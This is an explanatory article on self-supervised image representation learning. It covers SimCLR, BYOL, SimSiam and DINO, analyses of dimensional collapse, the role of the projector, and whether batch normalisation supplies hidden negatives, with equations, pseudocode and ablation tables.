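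Some of SimCLR's reputation for needing large batches comes from badly chosen learning rates. After 100 passes through the training data, Chen and colleagues' runs scored 57.5% with batches of 256 and 64.8% with batches of 8,192. When they changed the rule for scaling the learning rate with batch size, the small-batch score rose to 62.8% and the large-batch score stayed the same, so the gap shrank from about 7 points to 2. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021), which proposes a different contrastive loss, describes InfoNCE as failing in small-batch training. That overstates the problem, though losing a few points still matters.

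### False negatives

The loss treats every other image in the batch as a negative, even if it shows the same kind of object. If a batch contains two photographs of dogs, training pushes their embeddings apart, and such pairs are called false negatives. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so in a batch of 4,096 an average image has about four others of its own class. Each image contributes two augmented views, which makes about eight false negatives among 8,190 negatives. MoCo's queue holds about 65 false negatives per image. In a dataset with ten classes of equal size, about a tenth of all negatives would be false.

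Eight negatives in 8,190 can still have a large effect, because the gradient gives the most weight to near negatives, and a good encoder places images of the same kind near each other. If the eight have a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the anchor and all the others have 0, then at a temperature of 0.1 the eight account for about half of the total push. The loss therefore pushes images of dogs apart more strongly as the encoder gets better at recognising them.

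Wang and Isola discuss an analysis by Saunshi and colleagues (2019) that assumes hidden classes and predicts that representations get worse with many negatives. Experiments, including those with SimCLR and MoCo, have mostly found the opposite. The projector may prevent some of the predicted harm, since the loss pushes apart the projector's output embeddings, while the user keeps the representation from before the projector. That representation scores over 10 points higher than the embeddings on the probe.

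Dropping images of the same class from the denominator would solve the problem of false negatives, but it requires labels. Without labels, a correction has to rely on the similarities. The rule that Chen and colleagues used with the margin loss keeps only negatives that are farther away than the partner, so it also removes the closest false negatives. But they chose the rule to find difficult negatives, so the improvement it brought doesn't measure the harm from false ones. Raising the temperature also reduces the weight on false negatives, but it reduces the weight on genuine negatives that look similar too, and those are the most useful ones.

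The best evidence on how much harm false negatives do comes from Grill and colleagues, who added negative pairs to BYOL, which avoids collapse without them. With the negatives at full weight and a temperature of 0.3 or 1, accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.5% without negatives, so false negatives did no measurable net harm at those settings. At a temperature of 0.01, where the nearest negatives receive almost all the weight, accuracy fell to 53.9%. False negatives could explain that drop, but so could the instability of training on only one or two negatives at a time.

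## Why contrastive training still loses dimensions

Negative pairs prevent a network from giving every input the same embedding, but the network can still match each input to its positive pair without using every dimension. In practice, some dimensions go unused.

Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, with a two-layer projector and 128-dimensional embeddings. They then embedded the validation images and plotted the singular values of the embeddings' covariance matrix. Some had dropped to zero. The paper gives no count, but a Meta AI blog post by two of its four authors, *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022), puts the number at about 30. The embeddings therefore used roughly 98 of their 128 dimensions.

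### Augmentation that outweighs the data

To explain the lost dimensions, Jing and colleagues study a network simple enough to solve by hand. It has a single weight matrix $W$, so the embedding of an input $x$ is $z = Wx$. Augmentation adds random noise to $x$. The loss is InfoNCE with squared distances instead of cosine similarities, and the embeddings can have any length.

The gradient on each embedding is a weighted sum of differences between embeddings. In this network, every such difference is $W$ times a difference between inputs. With very small training steps, the weights therefore change at the rate

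$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1,$$

where

$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^\top, \qquad \hat\Sigma_1 = \sum_i (1-\alpha_{ii})(x_i' - x_i)(x_i' - x_i)^\top.$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are two views of image $i$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the probability that the loss assigns to image $j$ as the match for image $i$, and $\alpha_{ii}$ is the probability of the correct match. $\hat\Sigma_0$, which measures how much different images differ, makes the weights grow, while $\hat\Sigma_1$, which measures how much two views of the same image differ, makes them shrink.

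Suppose the inputs have two dimensions, shape and colour. Images differ a lot in shape and a little in colour, while the augmentation mostly changes colour:

$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $X$ stays fixed, the solution is $W(t) = W(0)\,e^{Xt}$. The weight on shape grows as $e^{3t}$ and the weight on colour decays as $e^{-2t}$. If both start at 1, then at $t = 1$ they are about 20 and 0.14. Variance is proportional to the square of the weight, so a unit of variation in colour adds about 22,000 times less variance to the embeddings than a unit of variation in shape, and the embeddings lie almost on a line.

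Jing and colleagues proved more generally that $W$ loses a dimension if $X$ is fixed and has a negative eigenvalue. They also simulated a network with 16 inputs and 16 outputs and added noise to half the input dimensions. Strong noise made some singular values of $W$ vanish.

### Slow growth in deeper networks

Dimensions also disappear when the augmentation is weak. In that case all the eigenvalues of $X$ are positive, so every weight in the one-layer network grows and none of the dimensions collapses. With two layers, $z = W_2 W_1 x$, and the weights change at the rates

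$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top W_2 W_1 X, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = W_2 W_1 X W_1^\top.$$

Each layer's growth now depends on the other layer's weights. These equations also imply that $W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$ never changes during training. As both matrices grow, this fixed difference becomes negligible by comparison, so $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ become nearly equal. The layers are then aligned, meaning the strongest output direction of the first layer is the strongest input direction of the second, and the remaining directions match in order of strength. The proof requires each matrix to have distinct singular values.

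After alignment, each direction $k$ has one singular value in each layer, and they grow together:

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \sigma_1\sigma_2^2\,x_k, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = \sigma_2\sigma_1^2\,x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the strength of $X$ in that direction. If both start at the same value $s$, this becomes $ds/dt = x_k s^3$. In a one-layer network it would be $ds/dt = x_k s$.

The cube makes a large difference. Take two directions with $x_k = 1$, one starting at $s = 1$ and the other at $s = 0.1$. In the one-layer network both grow by the same factor, so when the larger value reaches 10, the smaller reaches 1. In the two-layer network, solving the equation gives

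$$s(t) = \frac{s_0}{\sqrt{1 - 2s_0^2t}},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting value. When the larger value reaches 10, the smaller has only reached 0.1005. The weaker direction hasn't shrunk, but next to the stronger one it has practically disappeared. Jing and colleagues call this implicit regularisation, a tendency of gradient descent to find low-rank solutions without any penalty that asks for them.

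Their simulations with 16-by-16 matrices fit this account. The two layers aligned, and a few singular values stayed much smaller than the rest. More dimensions collapsed when more layers were added, and inserting ReLU, a common nonlinear function, between the layers gave a similar result.

### The shape of the loss near zero

Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, dispute the claim that strong augmentation is enough to remove a dimension. They ask where training can come to rest, instead of following the weights over time. For a linear network with Gaussian data and noise, they expand the loss around $W = 0$. In a single direction with weight $w$, it is approximately

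$$L(w) = -b\,w^2 + (a+c)^2\,w^4,$$

where $a$ is the variance between images, $c$ is the variance of the noise, and $b$ depends on which loss is used. If $b$ is positive, zero is the top of a hill and the weight settles at $w^2 = b/\big(2(a+c)^2\big)$. If $b$ is negative, zero is the bottom of a valley and the direction collapses.

For plain InfoNCE, $b = a$, so the noise drops out of $b$. This happens because the negatives are augmented views too, so views of two different images differ by the same kind of noise as two views of one image, plus the real difference between the images. In the shape and colour example, suppose shape has image variance 4 and noise variance 1, and colour has image variance 1 and noise variance 3. For colour, the loss pulls partners together with strength 3 and pushes negatives apart with strength $1 + 3 = 4$, so the push is stronger.

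The proof by Jing and colleagues does not account for this because it holds $X$ fixed. In training, $X$ changes because the probabilities $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on the weights. As the weight on colour approaches zero, images of similar colour no longer count as especially close in the loss, and the colour entry of $X$ becomes positive before the weight vanishes. Their simulation produced vanishing singular values, but their description suggests that only one of the two views carried noise, in which case the noise would not cancel.

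The disagreement is smaller in practice. In the example, the formula from Ziyin and colleagues gives $w^2 = 0.08$ for shape and about 0.03 for colour. Raising the colour noise from 3 to 30 cuts the colour value to about 0.0005. Strong augmentation therefore never removes a direction completely, but can shrink it until most measures would count it as lost.

Real SimCLR also differs from the plain linear model, and Ziyin and colleagues show that some of the differences bring true collapse back:

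- **Scaling embeddings to length 1.** Directions then compete for a fixed total length. A direction can collapse if its variation between images, relative to the noise, is too far below the average, and a strong enough augmentation always collapses it. In a simulation, the weakest directions had a data variance of about 0.2 and collapsed well before the noise reached that level.
- **Weight decay.** This penalty on large weights lowers $b$ by a fixed amount, so it removes directions in which images vary little.
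- **Leaving the partner out of the denominator.** This changes $b$ to $a - c/N$, where $N$ is the number of training images, so collapse requires enormous noise. Ziyin and colleagues attribute this version to SimCLR, but the loss that Chen and colleagues published keeps the partner in the denominator.

SimCLR scales its embeddings, which could account for some of the 30 missing dimensions. Nobody has separated the effect of scaling from that of slow growth in the trained network.

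The two analyses agree that a one-layer network with weak augmentation and no scaling or weight decay keeps all its dimensions. Their results on slow growth are also consistent. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, every resting point with fewer dimensions than possible is a saddle, from which some small change in the weights lowers the loss. Training can leave a saddle, but only slowly, because the loss is almost flat near it. With two layers, $w$ is a product of two weights, so for equal weights the loss term $-b\,w^2$ becomes $-b\,s^4$, which is flatter still and has a slope proportional to $s^3$, the same cubic dependence that Jing and colleagues found. Ziyin and colleagues leave the training path to future work, though they note that large learning rates and small batches can sometimes make training settle at a saddle.

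Both analyses rest mostly on linear networks. To check their result on practical networks, Ziyin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, then plotted the loss as they rescaled the last layer's weights. With stronger augmentation, the point where these weights are zero changed from a local maximum of the plotted loss to a local minimum, as in their linear model.

### The projector takes most of the loss

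Users keep the encoder's output (the representation) and discard the embeddings, so it matters which of the two collapses. Jing and colleagues compared the 2,048-dimensional representations of SimCLR encoders trained with and without a projector, and found collapse only in the encoder trained without one.

In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) found on three image datasets that the layer where the contrastive loss is computed loses dimensions, while the layer before it hardly changes. Without a projector, the encoder's own last layer loses dimensions.

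Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, explain why it helps for the projector to drop dimensions. If an augmentation moves an image's representation from $h$ to $h + v$, a linear projector can make the two embeddings identical by discarding the direction $v$, and the encoder can still keep that direction. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, with a projector from 512 dimensions to 128, stronger augmentation lowered the rank of the projector's weights, while the rank of the representation stayed at about 512.

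Jing and colleagues used their theory to predict which parts of a linear projector matter. If adjacent layers align, the encoder's last layer can adapt to any rotation in the projector, so a diagonal matrix should work as well as a full one. If training drives the projector towards low rank anyway, fixing it at low rank from the start should do no harm. A fixed diagonal matrix of ones and zeros has both properties. Their method, DirectCLR, applies this matrix by computing the loss on only the first part of the representation, though users still get the whole representation.

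They tested these predictions on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and 100 passes through the data:

| Projector used in training | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Linear, all singular values fixed at 1 | 52.2% |
| Linear, diagonal, trainable | 60.2% |
| Linear, trainable | 61.1% |
| Linear, low-rank, fixed | 62.3% |
| None, loss on part of the representation (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Two-layer, nonlinear | 66.5% |

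The projector with all its singular values fixed at 1 can rotate the representation but can't drop or shrink any direction, and it performs barely better than no projector. The fixed low-rank projectors slightly outperform the trainable linear one. This suggests that most of the benefit of a linear projector comes from keeping some directions of the representation out of the loss.

The ignored part of the representation receives no gradient directly, but it still contains useful information because ResNet's last block adds its input to its output. Gradients from the selected part flow back through the block to all channels of its input, and the addition then copies those channels into the full representation. A probe on the selected part alone scored 47.9%, so the rest contributes. The selection also has to stay the same throughout training, since choosing a random part at every step gave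 only 43.0%.

DirectCLR doesn't explain why the nonlinear projector is almost 4 points better, and Jing and colleagues say their theory can't fully explain how a nonlinear projector prevents collapse. DirectCLR also relies on the encoder's last block to act as a nonlinear projector. Its advantage over using no projector was much smaller when Manna and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 52.8% without a projector, 53.2% with DirectCLR and 56.3% with a standard projector.

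Manna and colleagues also tried holding some of the encoder's 512 output dimensions at zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 49.4% with 312 dimensions zeroed and was 52.5% with only 32 zeroed, slightly below the result with none. The zeroed dimensions carry no information even after training, unlike those that the loss ignores in DirectCLR. Discarding dimensions does not help by itself, but the encoder benefits when the loss ignores dimensions that the user keeps.

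### When losing dimensions does harm

Meta AI presents dimensional collapse as wasted capacity that may stop contrastive methods from scaling. The 30 missing dimensions are weak evidence for this because they were missing from the embeddings, which the user discards. The comparison without a projector is more relevant because the representation itself collapsed, and accuracy was 15 points lower than with the nonlinear projector.

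However, the missing dimensions may explain only a small part of that gap. Manna and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the rows of the last layer's weight matrix at length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On the CIFAR datasets, this raised the singular values of representations trained without a projector. But accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose only from 52.8% to 53.1%, compared with 56.3% with a projector. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 45.82% to 46.82%. The penalty might restore the missing dimensions but not the information that the projector would have preserved.

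Cosentino and colleagues found that their strongest augmentations, with crops as small as 8% of the image, produced the projector with the lowest rank and the encoder with the highest accuracy. With weak augmentations, the projector kept its rank but the encoder was worse. Low rank in the projector is therefore compatible with a good representation. The result doesn't prove that collapse improves the encoder, because changing the augmentations also changes what the encoder has to learn.

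Ziyin and colleagues argue that collapse is neither good nor bad in itself, and they built an example in which they could control it. The inputs have two dimensions, and the later task depends only on the first. They halved the weight of the loss term that pushes images apart, which reduces the push to $(a+c)/2$ and leaves the pull at $c$. The difference, $b$, is then $(a-c)/2$, so a direction collapses completely once its noise variance $c$ exceeds its variance between images $a$. When they added equal noise to both dimensions, the network eventually lost the first, and its predictions got worse. When they concentrated the noise in the second dimension, the network lost that one instead, and its predictions improved.

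With the earlier numbers for shape and colour, $b$ would be $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ for shape and $(1-3)/2 = -1$ for colour, so the network would discard colour. That is useful for recognising cars, which come in many colours, but it would ruin a representation meant for judging whether fruit is ripe. The network would lose colour because whoever chose the colour augmentation treated colour as irrelevant, so Ziyin and colleagues advise people to design augmentations using knowledge of the task.

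Losing dimensions to slow growth in deep networks is harder to justify, because the random starting weights partly determine which directions grow slowly. Training can therefore discard information that no augmentation was meant to remove.

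## BYOL and SimSiam: predictor, stop-gradient and moving-average target

BYOL and SimSiam use no negative pairs, so nothing in their losses pushes the embeddings of different images apart. A constant output minimizes the loss in both methods, but normal training doesn't converge to one. Both methods attach a predictor to one branch and put a stop-gradient on the other. BYOL also takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the network.

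### One training step of BYOL

BYOL has two networks. The online network, with weights $\theta$, consists of an encoder, a projector and a predictor. The target network, with weights $\xi$, has only an encoder and a projector. The online network receives one view of an image and is trained to predict the target network's embedding of the other view.

```
x1, x2 = augment(x), augment(x)
p1, p2 = predictor(online(x1)), predictor(online(x2))
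t1, t2 = stop_gradient(target(x1)), stop_gradient(target(x2))
loss   = distance(p1, t2) + distance(p2, t1)
theta  = optimiser_step(theta, loss)
xi     = tau * xi + (1 - tau) * theta
```

The distance is the squared distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length 1, which equals $2 - 2\cos(p_1, t_2)$.

The optimiser changes only $\theta$. The last line then moves the target weights slightly towards the online weights, excluding the predictor, which the target network lacks. Grill and colleagues start $\tau$ at 0.996 and raise it to 1 during training. At 0.996, the target weights are an average of past online weights with a mean age of about 250 steps. MoCo updates its second encoder in the same way, but uses it to supply negatives.

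A constant output brings this loss to zero even with the predictor, and the gradient is then zero too. If the two networks also have the same weights, averaging them changes nothing, so training would stay there. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions exist but never saw training converge to one. They point out that the update of $\xi$ doesn't follow the gradient of the loss, so there is no reason to assume that training minimises the loss over both sets of weights.

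The idea for BYOL came from an experiment with a target that can't collapse because it never changes. Grill and colleagues took a network with random weights, which scores 1.4% on the ImageNet probe, and trained a second network to predict its outputs. The second network scored 18.8%. In principle, one could then use the better network as the next target and repeat, which BYOL's moving average does continuously.

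### What BYOL needs

Grill and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and trained each variant for 300 passes through ImageNet.

| Variant of BYOL | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moving-average target, $\tau$ starting at 0.99 | 72.5% |
| Moving-average target, $\tau$ starting at 0.999 | 69.8% |
| Moving-average target, $\tau$ starting at 0.9 | 68.4% |
| Fixed random target | 18.8% |
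| No averaging | 0.3% |
| No averaging, faster-learning predictor | 66.5% |
| No averaging, best linear predictor computed for each batch | 52.5% |
| No predictor | 0.2% |

The 0.3% for "no averaging" is uncertain because the paper reports it for two different variants. In the main text, it is the score for a target that copies the online weights at every step, with a stop-gradient. In the appendix, that variant scores 5.5%, and the 0.3% belongs to one where gradients also flow into the target. Both scores are failures, but 5.5% is well above the 0.1% of a constant output, so copying the weights may not cause complete collapse.

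Without a moving-average target, the predictor has to learn faster than the rest of the network. Doubling its learning rate was enough to reach 62.8% accuracy. When Grill and colleagues raised the projector's learning rate by the same factor as the predictor's, accuracy stayed low. They suggest that the moving average helps by changing the target slowly enough for the predictor to keep up. The predictor can be simple, since a single linear layer scored 71.5%.

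Another experiment left out the scaling to length 1. The embeddings' length grew to about 3 million and levelled off, even though shrinking them towards zero would have lowered the squared distance. The probe still scored 67.4%.

BYOL also depends less than SimCLR on the choice of augmentations. With random crops alone, BYOL's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 59.4%, while SimCLR's fell from 67.9% to 40.3%. Crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a contrastive network can match most of them by colour, and training then does little to make it learn other features. Grill and colleagues believe that BYOL suffers less because its online network predicts the target embedding better when it keeps any information that embedding contains.

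### One training step of SimSiam

SimSiam drops the second set of weights, and each view's embedding serves as the target for the other.

```
x1, x2 = augment(x), augment(x)
z1, z2 = network(x1), network(x2)
p1, p2 = predictor(z1), predictor(z2)
loss   = - cosine(p1, stop_gradient(z2)) / 2
         - cosine(p2, stop_gradient(z1)) / 2
theta  = optimiser_step(theta, loss)
```

Here $\theta$ includes the predictor, which reduces 2,048 numbers to 512 and expands them back to 2,048. A constant output again reaches the lowest possible loss, which is -1.

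Chen and He trained their variants for 100 passes.

| Variant of SimSiam | Linear probe accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.7% | No collapse |
| No stop-gradient | 0.1% | Loss reached -1, complete collapse |
| No predictor | 0.1% | Collapse |
| Predictor frozen at random weights | 1.5% | Loss stayed high, no convergence |
| Predictor's learning rate held constant | 68.1% | No collapse |

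Training with a frozen predictor fails because the predictor can't adapt to the embeddings, but the embeddings don't collapse. In the standard run, the learning rate of the whole network falls towards zero. Keeping the predictor's rate constant gave slightly better results, perhaps because the predictor has to keep adapting to an encoder that is still changing.

Chen and He also tried replacing the cosine loss with a cross-entropy loss and, separately, using only one of the two loss terms. Neither change caused collapse.

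### Why the stop-gradient does nothing without a predictor

Removing the predictor makes SimSiam collapse even though the stop-gradient is still there. This follows from the gradient. Let $D(a, b)$ be the negative cosine, which is the same in either order. Without a predictor, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}D(z_1, \operatorname{sg}(z_2)) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(z_2, \operatorname{sg}(z_1)),$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ marks a stop-gradient. The first term changes the weights only through $z_1$, and the second only through $z_2$:

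$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial D(z_1, z_2)}{\partial z_1} + \left(\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial D(z_1, z_2)}{\partial z_2}\right].$$

By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is the full gradient of $D(z_1, z_2)$, the loss with neither a stop-gradient nor a predictor. Each term supplies the part of the gradient that the stop-gradient removes from the other. The stop-gradient therefore only halves the gradient, and the network still moves in the same direction, towards agreement.

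With a predictor $h$, the two loss terms contain different functions, $D(h(z_1), z_2)$ and $D(h(z_2), z_1)$. The stop-gradient in the first term removes the gradient that would move $z_2$ towards $h(z_1)$, and the second term doesn't restore it.

The derivation requires both loss terms, but Chen and He found that a version with only one term also fails without a predictor. The same argument holds on average for that version, because both views come from the same random process and swapping them leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

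In one test, Chen and He broke this symmetry without the predictor by storing a running average of each image's past embeddings and using it as the target. This version scored 55.0%.

### Is the moving average necessary?

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the moving average is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding collapse. SimSiam avoids collapse without it, and so does BYOL with a faster-learning predictor. BYOL with the moving average but no predictor reaches 0.2% accuracy.

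The average does seem to improve accuracy. Chen and He trained both methods for different lengths of time:

| Passes through ImageNet | SimSiam | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68.1% | 66.5% |
| 200 | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| 400 | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| 800 | 71.3% | 74.3% |

BYOL gains more than SimSiam from long training, but the moving average may not account for the whole gap, because BYOL's runs used batches of 4,096 and SimSiam's used 256. Grill and colleagues made a cleaner comparison because they compared only versions of BYOL. Their best run without the moving average scored 66.9%, about 6 points below the standard version.

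Neither team found out why SimSiam works without either the moving average or the faster predictor, while BYOL needs one of them. The methods differ in optimiser, batch size, predictor shape and placement of normalisation layers. A predictor that always keeps up perfectly with the encoder may not be the explanation, since Tian, Chen and Ganguli's *Understanding self supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021) cites a result of Chen and He's in which accuracy dropped when the predictor had too many updates.

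### Partial collapse in narrow networks

SimSiam works well with a ResNet-50 but not with smaller networks. In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) trained it on ImageNet with a ResNet-18, which has about half as many weights, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 30.0%. BYOL scored about 47.5% with the same network, and MoCo-v3, a contrastive method, scored 53.8%, so a ResNet-18 is large enough to learn much more than it did with SimSiam.

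The cause was dimensional collapse in the representation that the user keeps. About 80 of the ResNet-18's 512 singular values had fallen to zero. BYOL and MoCo-v3 did not collapse this way, so the moving average is important for small networks even though a ResNet-50 can do without it.

Li and colleagues argue that collapse depends on the size of the network relative to the complexity of the data. To test this, they trained small networks on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, always for 500,000 steps. With 1% of the images, a ResNet-18 kept all its dimensions. Its accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier peaked at 5% of the images and then fell as they added more, although more data normally improves accuracy. For a ResNet-34, the peak came at 10%. The problem was not visible in the loss.

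"Too small" turns out to mean too narrow:

| Network | Weights | Numbers in the representation | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 512 | 30.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 512 | 16.8% |
| 50 layers, narrow | 31.9 million | 512 | 17.5% |
| 26 layers, wide | 16.0 million | 2,048 | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2,048 | 68.1% |

The wide network with 16 million weights beats the narrow one with twice as many. Li and colleagues suggest that a narrow network can lose more information with each extra layer. The wide networks also use a different kind of internal block, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of width.

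Li and colleagues combined the training loss with a measure of collapse, based on how quickly the singular values fall off, to predict accuracy without labels. Across 22 trained networks, a linear formula using both explained 95% of the variation in probe accuracy, compared with 6% for the loss alone and 21% for the collapse measure alone. The 95% is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears, because they fitted the formula to the same 22 networks, all of them ResNet-18s or ResNet-34s.

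Changing the order of the training images also reduced the collapse. Li and colleagues split ImageNet into 100 chunks and trained on each in turn, discarding it before starting the next. With the same number of training steps, this raised accuracy from 30.0% to 44.5% for the ResNet-18 and from 16.8% to 45.0% for the ResNet-34. Switching to ordinary training after 40 chunks raised it further, to 48.3% and 50.3%. Li and colleagues don't fully explain why this works. For the ResNet-50, which hadn't collapsed, training only on successive chunks cut accuracy to 55.9%, probably because the network forgot earlier images.

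### Does batch normalisation supply hidden negatives?

Soon after BYOL appeared, Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht argued in Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020) that the method was implicitly contrastive. When they reimplemented it, they accidentally left out batch normalisation in the projector and predictor, and the network learned nothing. Batch normalisation uses statistics of the whole batch, so each image's output depends on the other images in the batch. Fetterman and Albrecht concluded that these other images act as hidden negatives.

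They trained a ResNet-18 on STL-10, a set of small photographs, and measured accuracy over the first ten passes.

| Normalisation in the projector and predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation in both | 57.7% |
| Batch normalisation in the projector only | 55.3% |
| Batch normalisation in the predictor only | 48.0% |
| Layer normalisation in both | 29.4% |
| None | 28.3% |
| Untrained network, for comparison | 28.8% |

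Layer normalisation, which rescales each image's values using only that image, didn't help. With no normalisation in the projector and predictor, the embeddings of different images had a cosine similarity of 0.9999, so they had collapsed. With batch normalisation, the similarity was 0.27 for different images and 0.88 for two views of the same image. A network with an explicit contrastive loss reached 44.1% without normalisation in these layers, which suggested that only methods without negatives need normalisation there.

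The BYOL team's reply, *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (Richemond, Grill and colleagues, 2020), agreed that removing every batch normalisation layer makes BYOL fail, but attributed the failure to bad starting weights. Batch normalisation corrects the scale of the signals passing through a deep network, and without it a badly scaled target network gives the online network poor targets from the start.

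To separate the two explanations, they ran one batch through the network with batch normalisation, recorded the means and standard deviations, and removed the normalisation layers. They then used the recorded values to set the initial values of trainable scales and offsets, so that signals started at the same scale as before. Without batch normalisation, each image's output no longer depended on the other images in the batch. In another version, they used group normalisation, which works within a single image, and weight standardisation, which rescales the weights. They trained each version for 1,000 passes through ImageNet.

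| BYOL variant | Linear probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 74.3% |
| No normalisation, standard starting weights | 0.1% |
| No normalisation, corrected starting scale | 65.7% |
| Group normalisation and weight standardisation | 73.9% |

The third row shows that BYOL can avoid collapse without comparing images, and the fourth shows that it can do so with almost no loss of accuracy. Hidden negatives could therefore explain at most 0.4 points of BYOL's accuracy. The team adjusted the learning rate, weight decay and target update rate for the last version, but tuning these can't introduce a comparison between images.

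Another result from Richemond and colleagues supports the explanation based on starting weights. SimCLR also scored 0.1% when they removed all normalisation, even though it uses explicit negatives. With layer normalisation throughout, however, SimCLR scored 68.0% and BYOL 0.1%, so BYOL is more sensitive to the kind of normalisation.

Fetterman and Albrecht had already acknowledged, after the BYOL team contacted them, that their network could learn without any batch normalisation if they added weight decay or switched to LARS, the optimiser that BYOL normally uses. However, accuracy was much lower, and the runs collapsed without careful tuning. Their results show that batch normalisation makes BYOL more robust, but their claim that contrast between images is essential to BYOL does not hold up.

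They also claimed that batch normalisation makes collapse impossible. Chen and He's run without a stop-gradient contradicts this, because it collapsed despite having the same batch normalisation as the successful run. If all the inputs to a batch normalisation layer are identical, subtracting their mean leaves zeros, and the layer outputs its learned offset for every image.

SimSiam scored 34.6% without batch normalisation in the projector and predictor, and it did not collapse. This is limited evidence against hidden negatives, because the encoder still had batch normalisation. Fetterman and Albrecht had found that batch normalisation in the encoder alone also eventually separates the images. The versions of BYOL that use no batch statistics provide stronger evidence.

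### DINO: centring and sharpening

DINO keeps BYOL's moving-average target but has no predictor. Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, call the trained network the student and the moving-average network the teacher. Each network gives an image $K$ scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities over $K$ categories that nobody has defined in advance. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for another view, with the loss

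$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t(k)\,\log P_s(k), \qquad P_t = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t - c}{\tau_t}\right), \qquad P_s = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_s}{\tau_s}\right).$$

Here $g_t$ and $g_s$ are the teacher's and student's scores, $\tau_t$ and $\tau_s$ are their temperatures, and $c$ is a running average of the teacher's scores across batches.

Subtracting $c$ is called centring. Without it, both networks could put every image in the same category with probability 1, which gives a loss of 0. With centring, a category that scores highly for every image loses its advantage. If all images get identical scores, subtracting the average leaves zeros, so the output is still collapsed, with probability $1/K$ for every category and a loss of $\log K$.

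Sharpening counteracts the uniform output by giving the teacher a low temperature. Two categories with scores of 0.2 and 0 have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 at a temperature of 1, but 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.05. When all the scores are nearly equal, a student can match a sharpened teacher only by making its score differences larger than the teacher's by a factor of about $\tau_s/\tau_t$. If the teacher's temperature is half the student's, small differences between images double, and the moving average then carries the larger differences back to the teacher.

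Caron and colleagues tested this by removing each operation in turn. They split the loss into the entropy of the teacher's probabilities and the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Removing either operation sent the KL divergence to zero, which they take as a sign of constant output. The entropy indicated the kind of collapse. It went to 0 without centring, meaning that all the probability was on one category, and to $\log K$ without sharpening, meaning that the output was uniform across all $K$ categories. Training with both operations avoided both kinds of collapse.

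DINO's centring uses other images, since $c$ is an average over batches, so in that respect DINO is closer than BYOL to what Fetterman and Albrecht described. In *The Common Stability Mechanism Behind Most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches*, Jha, Blaschko and colleagues (2024) argue that DINO, BYOL, SimSiam and contrastive methods all avoid collapse by keeping the average embedding small.

### What large systems use now

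Moving-average teachers are still common in large vision systems. DINOv2 keeps DINO's teacher but replaces its centring with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm (*Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"*, 2025). This algorithm rescales the teacher's scores across a batch to balance the images among the categories, which prevents them from all being assigned to one category.

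DINOv3 (Siméoni et al., 2025) extends this student-teacher training to a model with 7 billion weights. Its training set has 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). At this scale, a partial form of collapse appears inside individual images. The embeddings of different patches become too similar over long training runs (*How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research*, 2026). DINOv3 counters this with Gram anchoring, which penalises the student when the similarities between its patch embeddings move away from those of an earlier teacher.

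Newer projects reuse much of this method. *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems* (2026) applies it to electron microscope images of molecules, combining a moving-average teacher with Sinkhorn-Knopp targets and Gram anchoring. It also adds KoLeo, which penalizes embeddings too close to their nearest neighbour, so the system doesn't rely on the teacher alone to keep embeddings apart.

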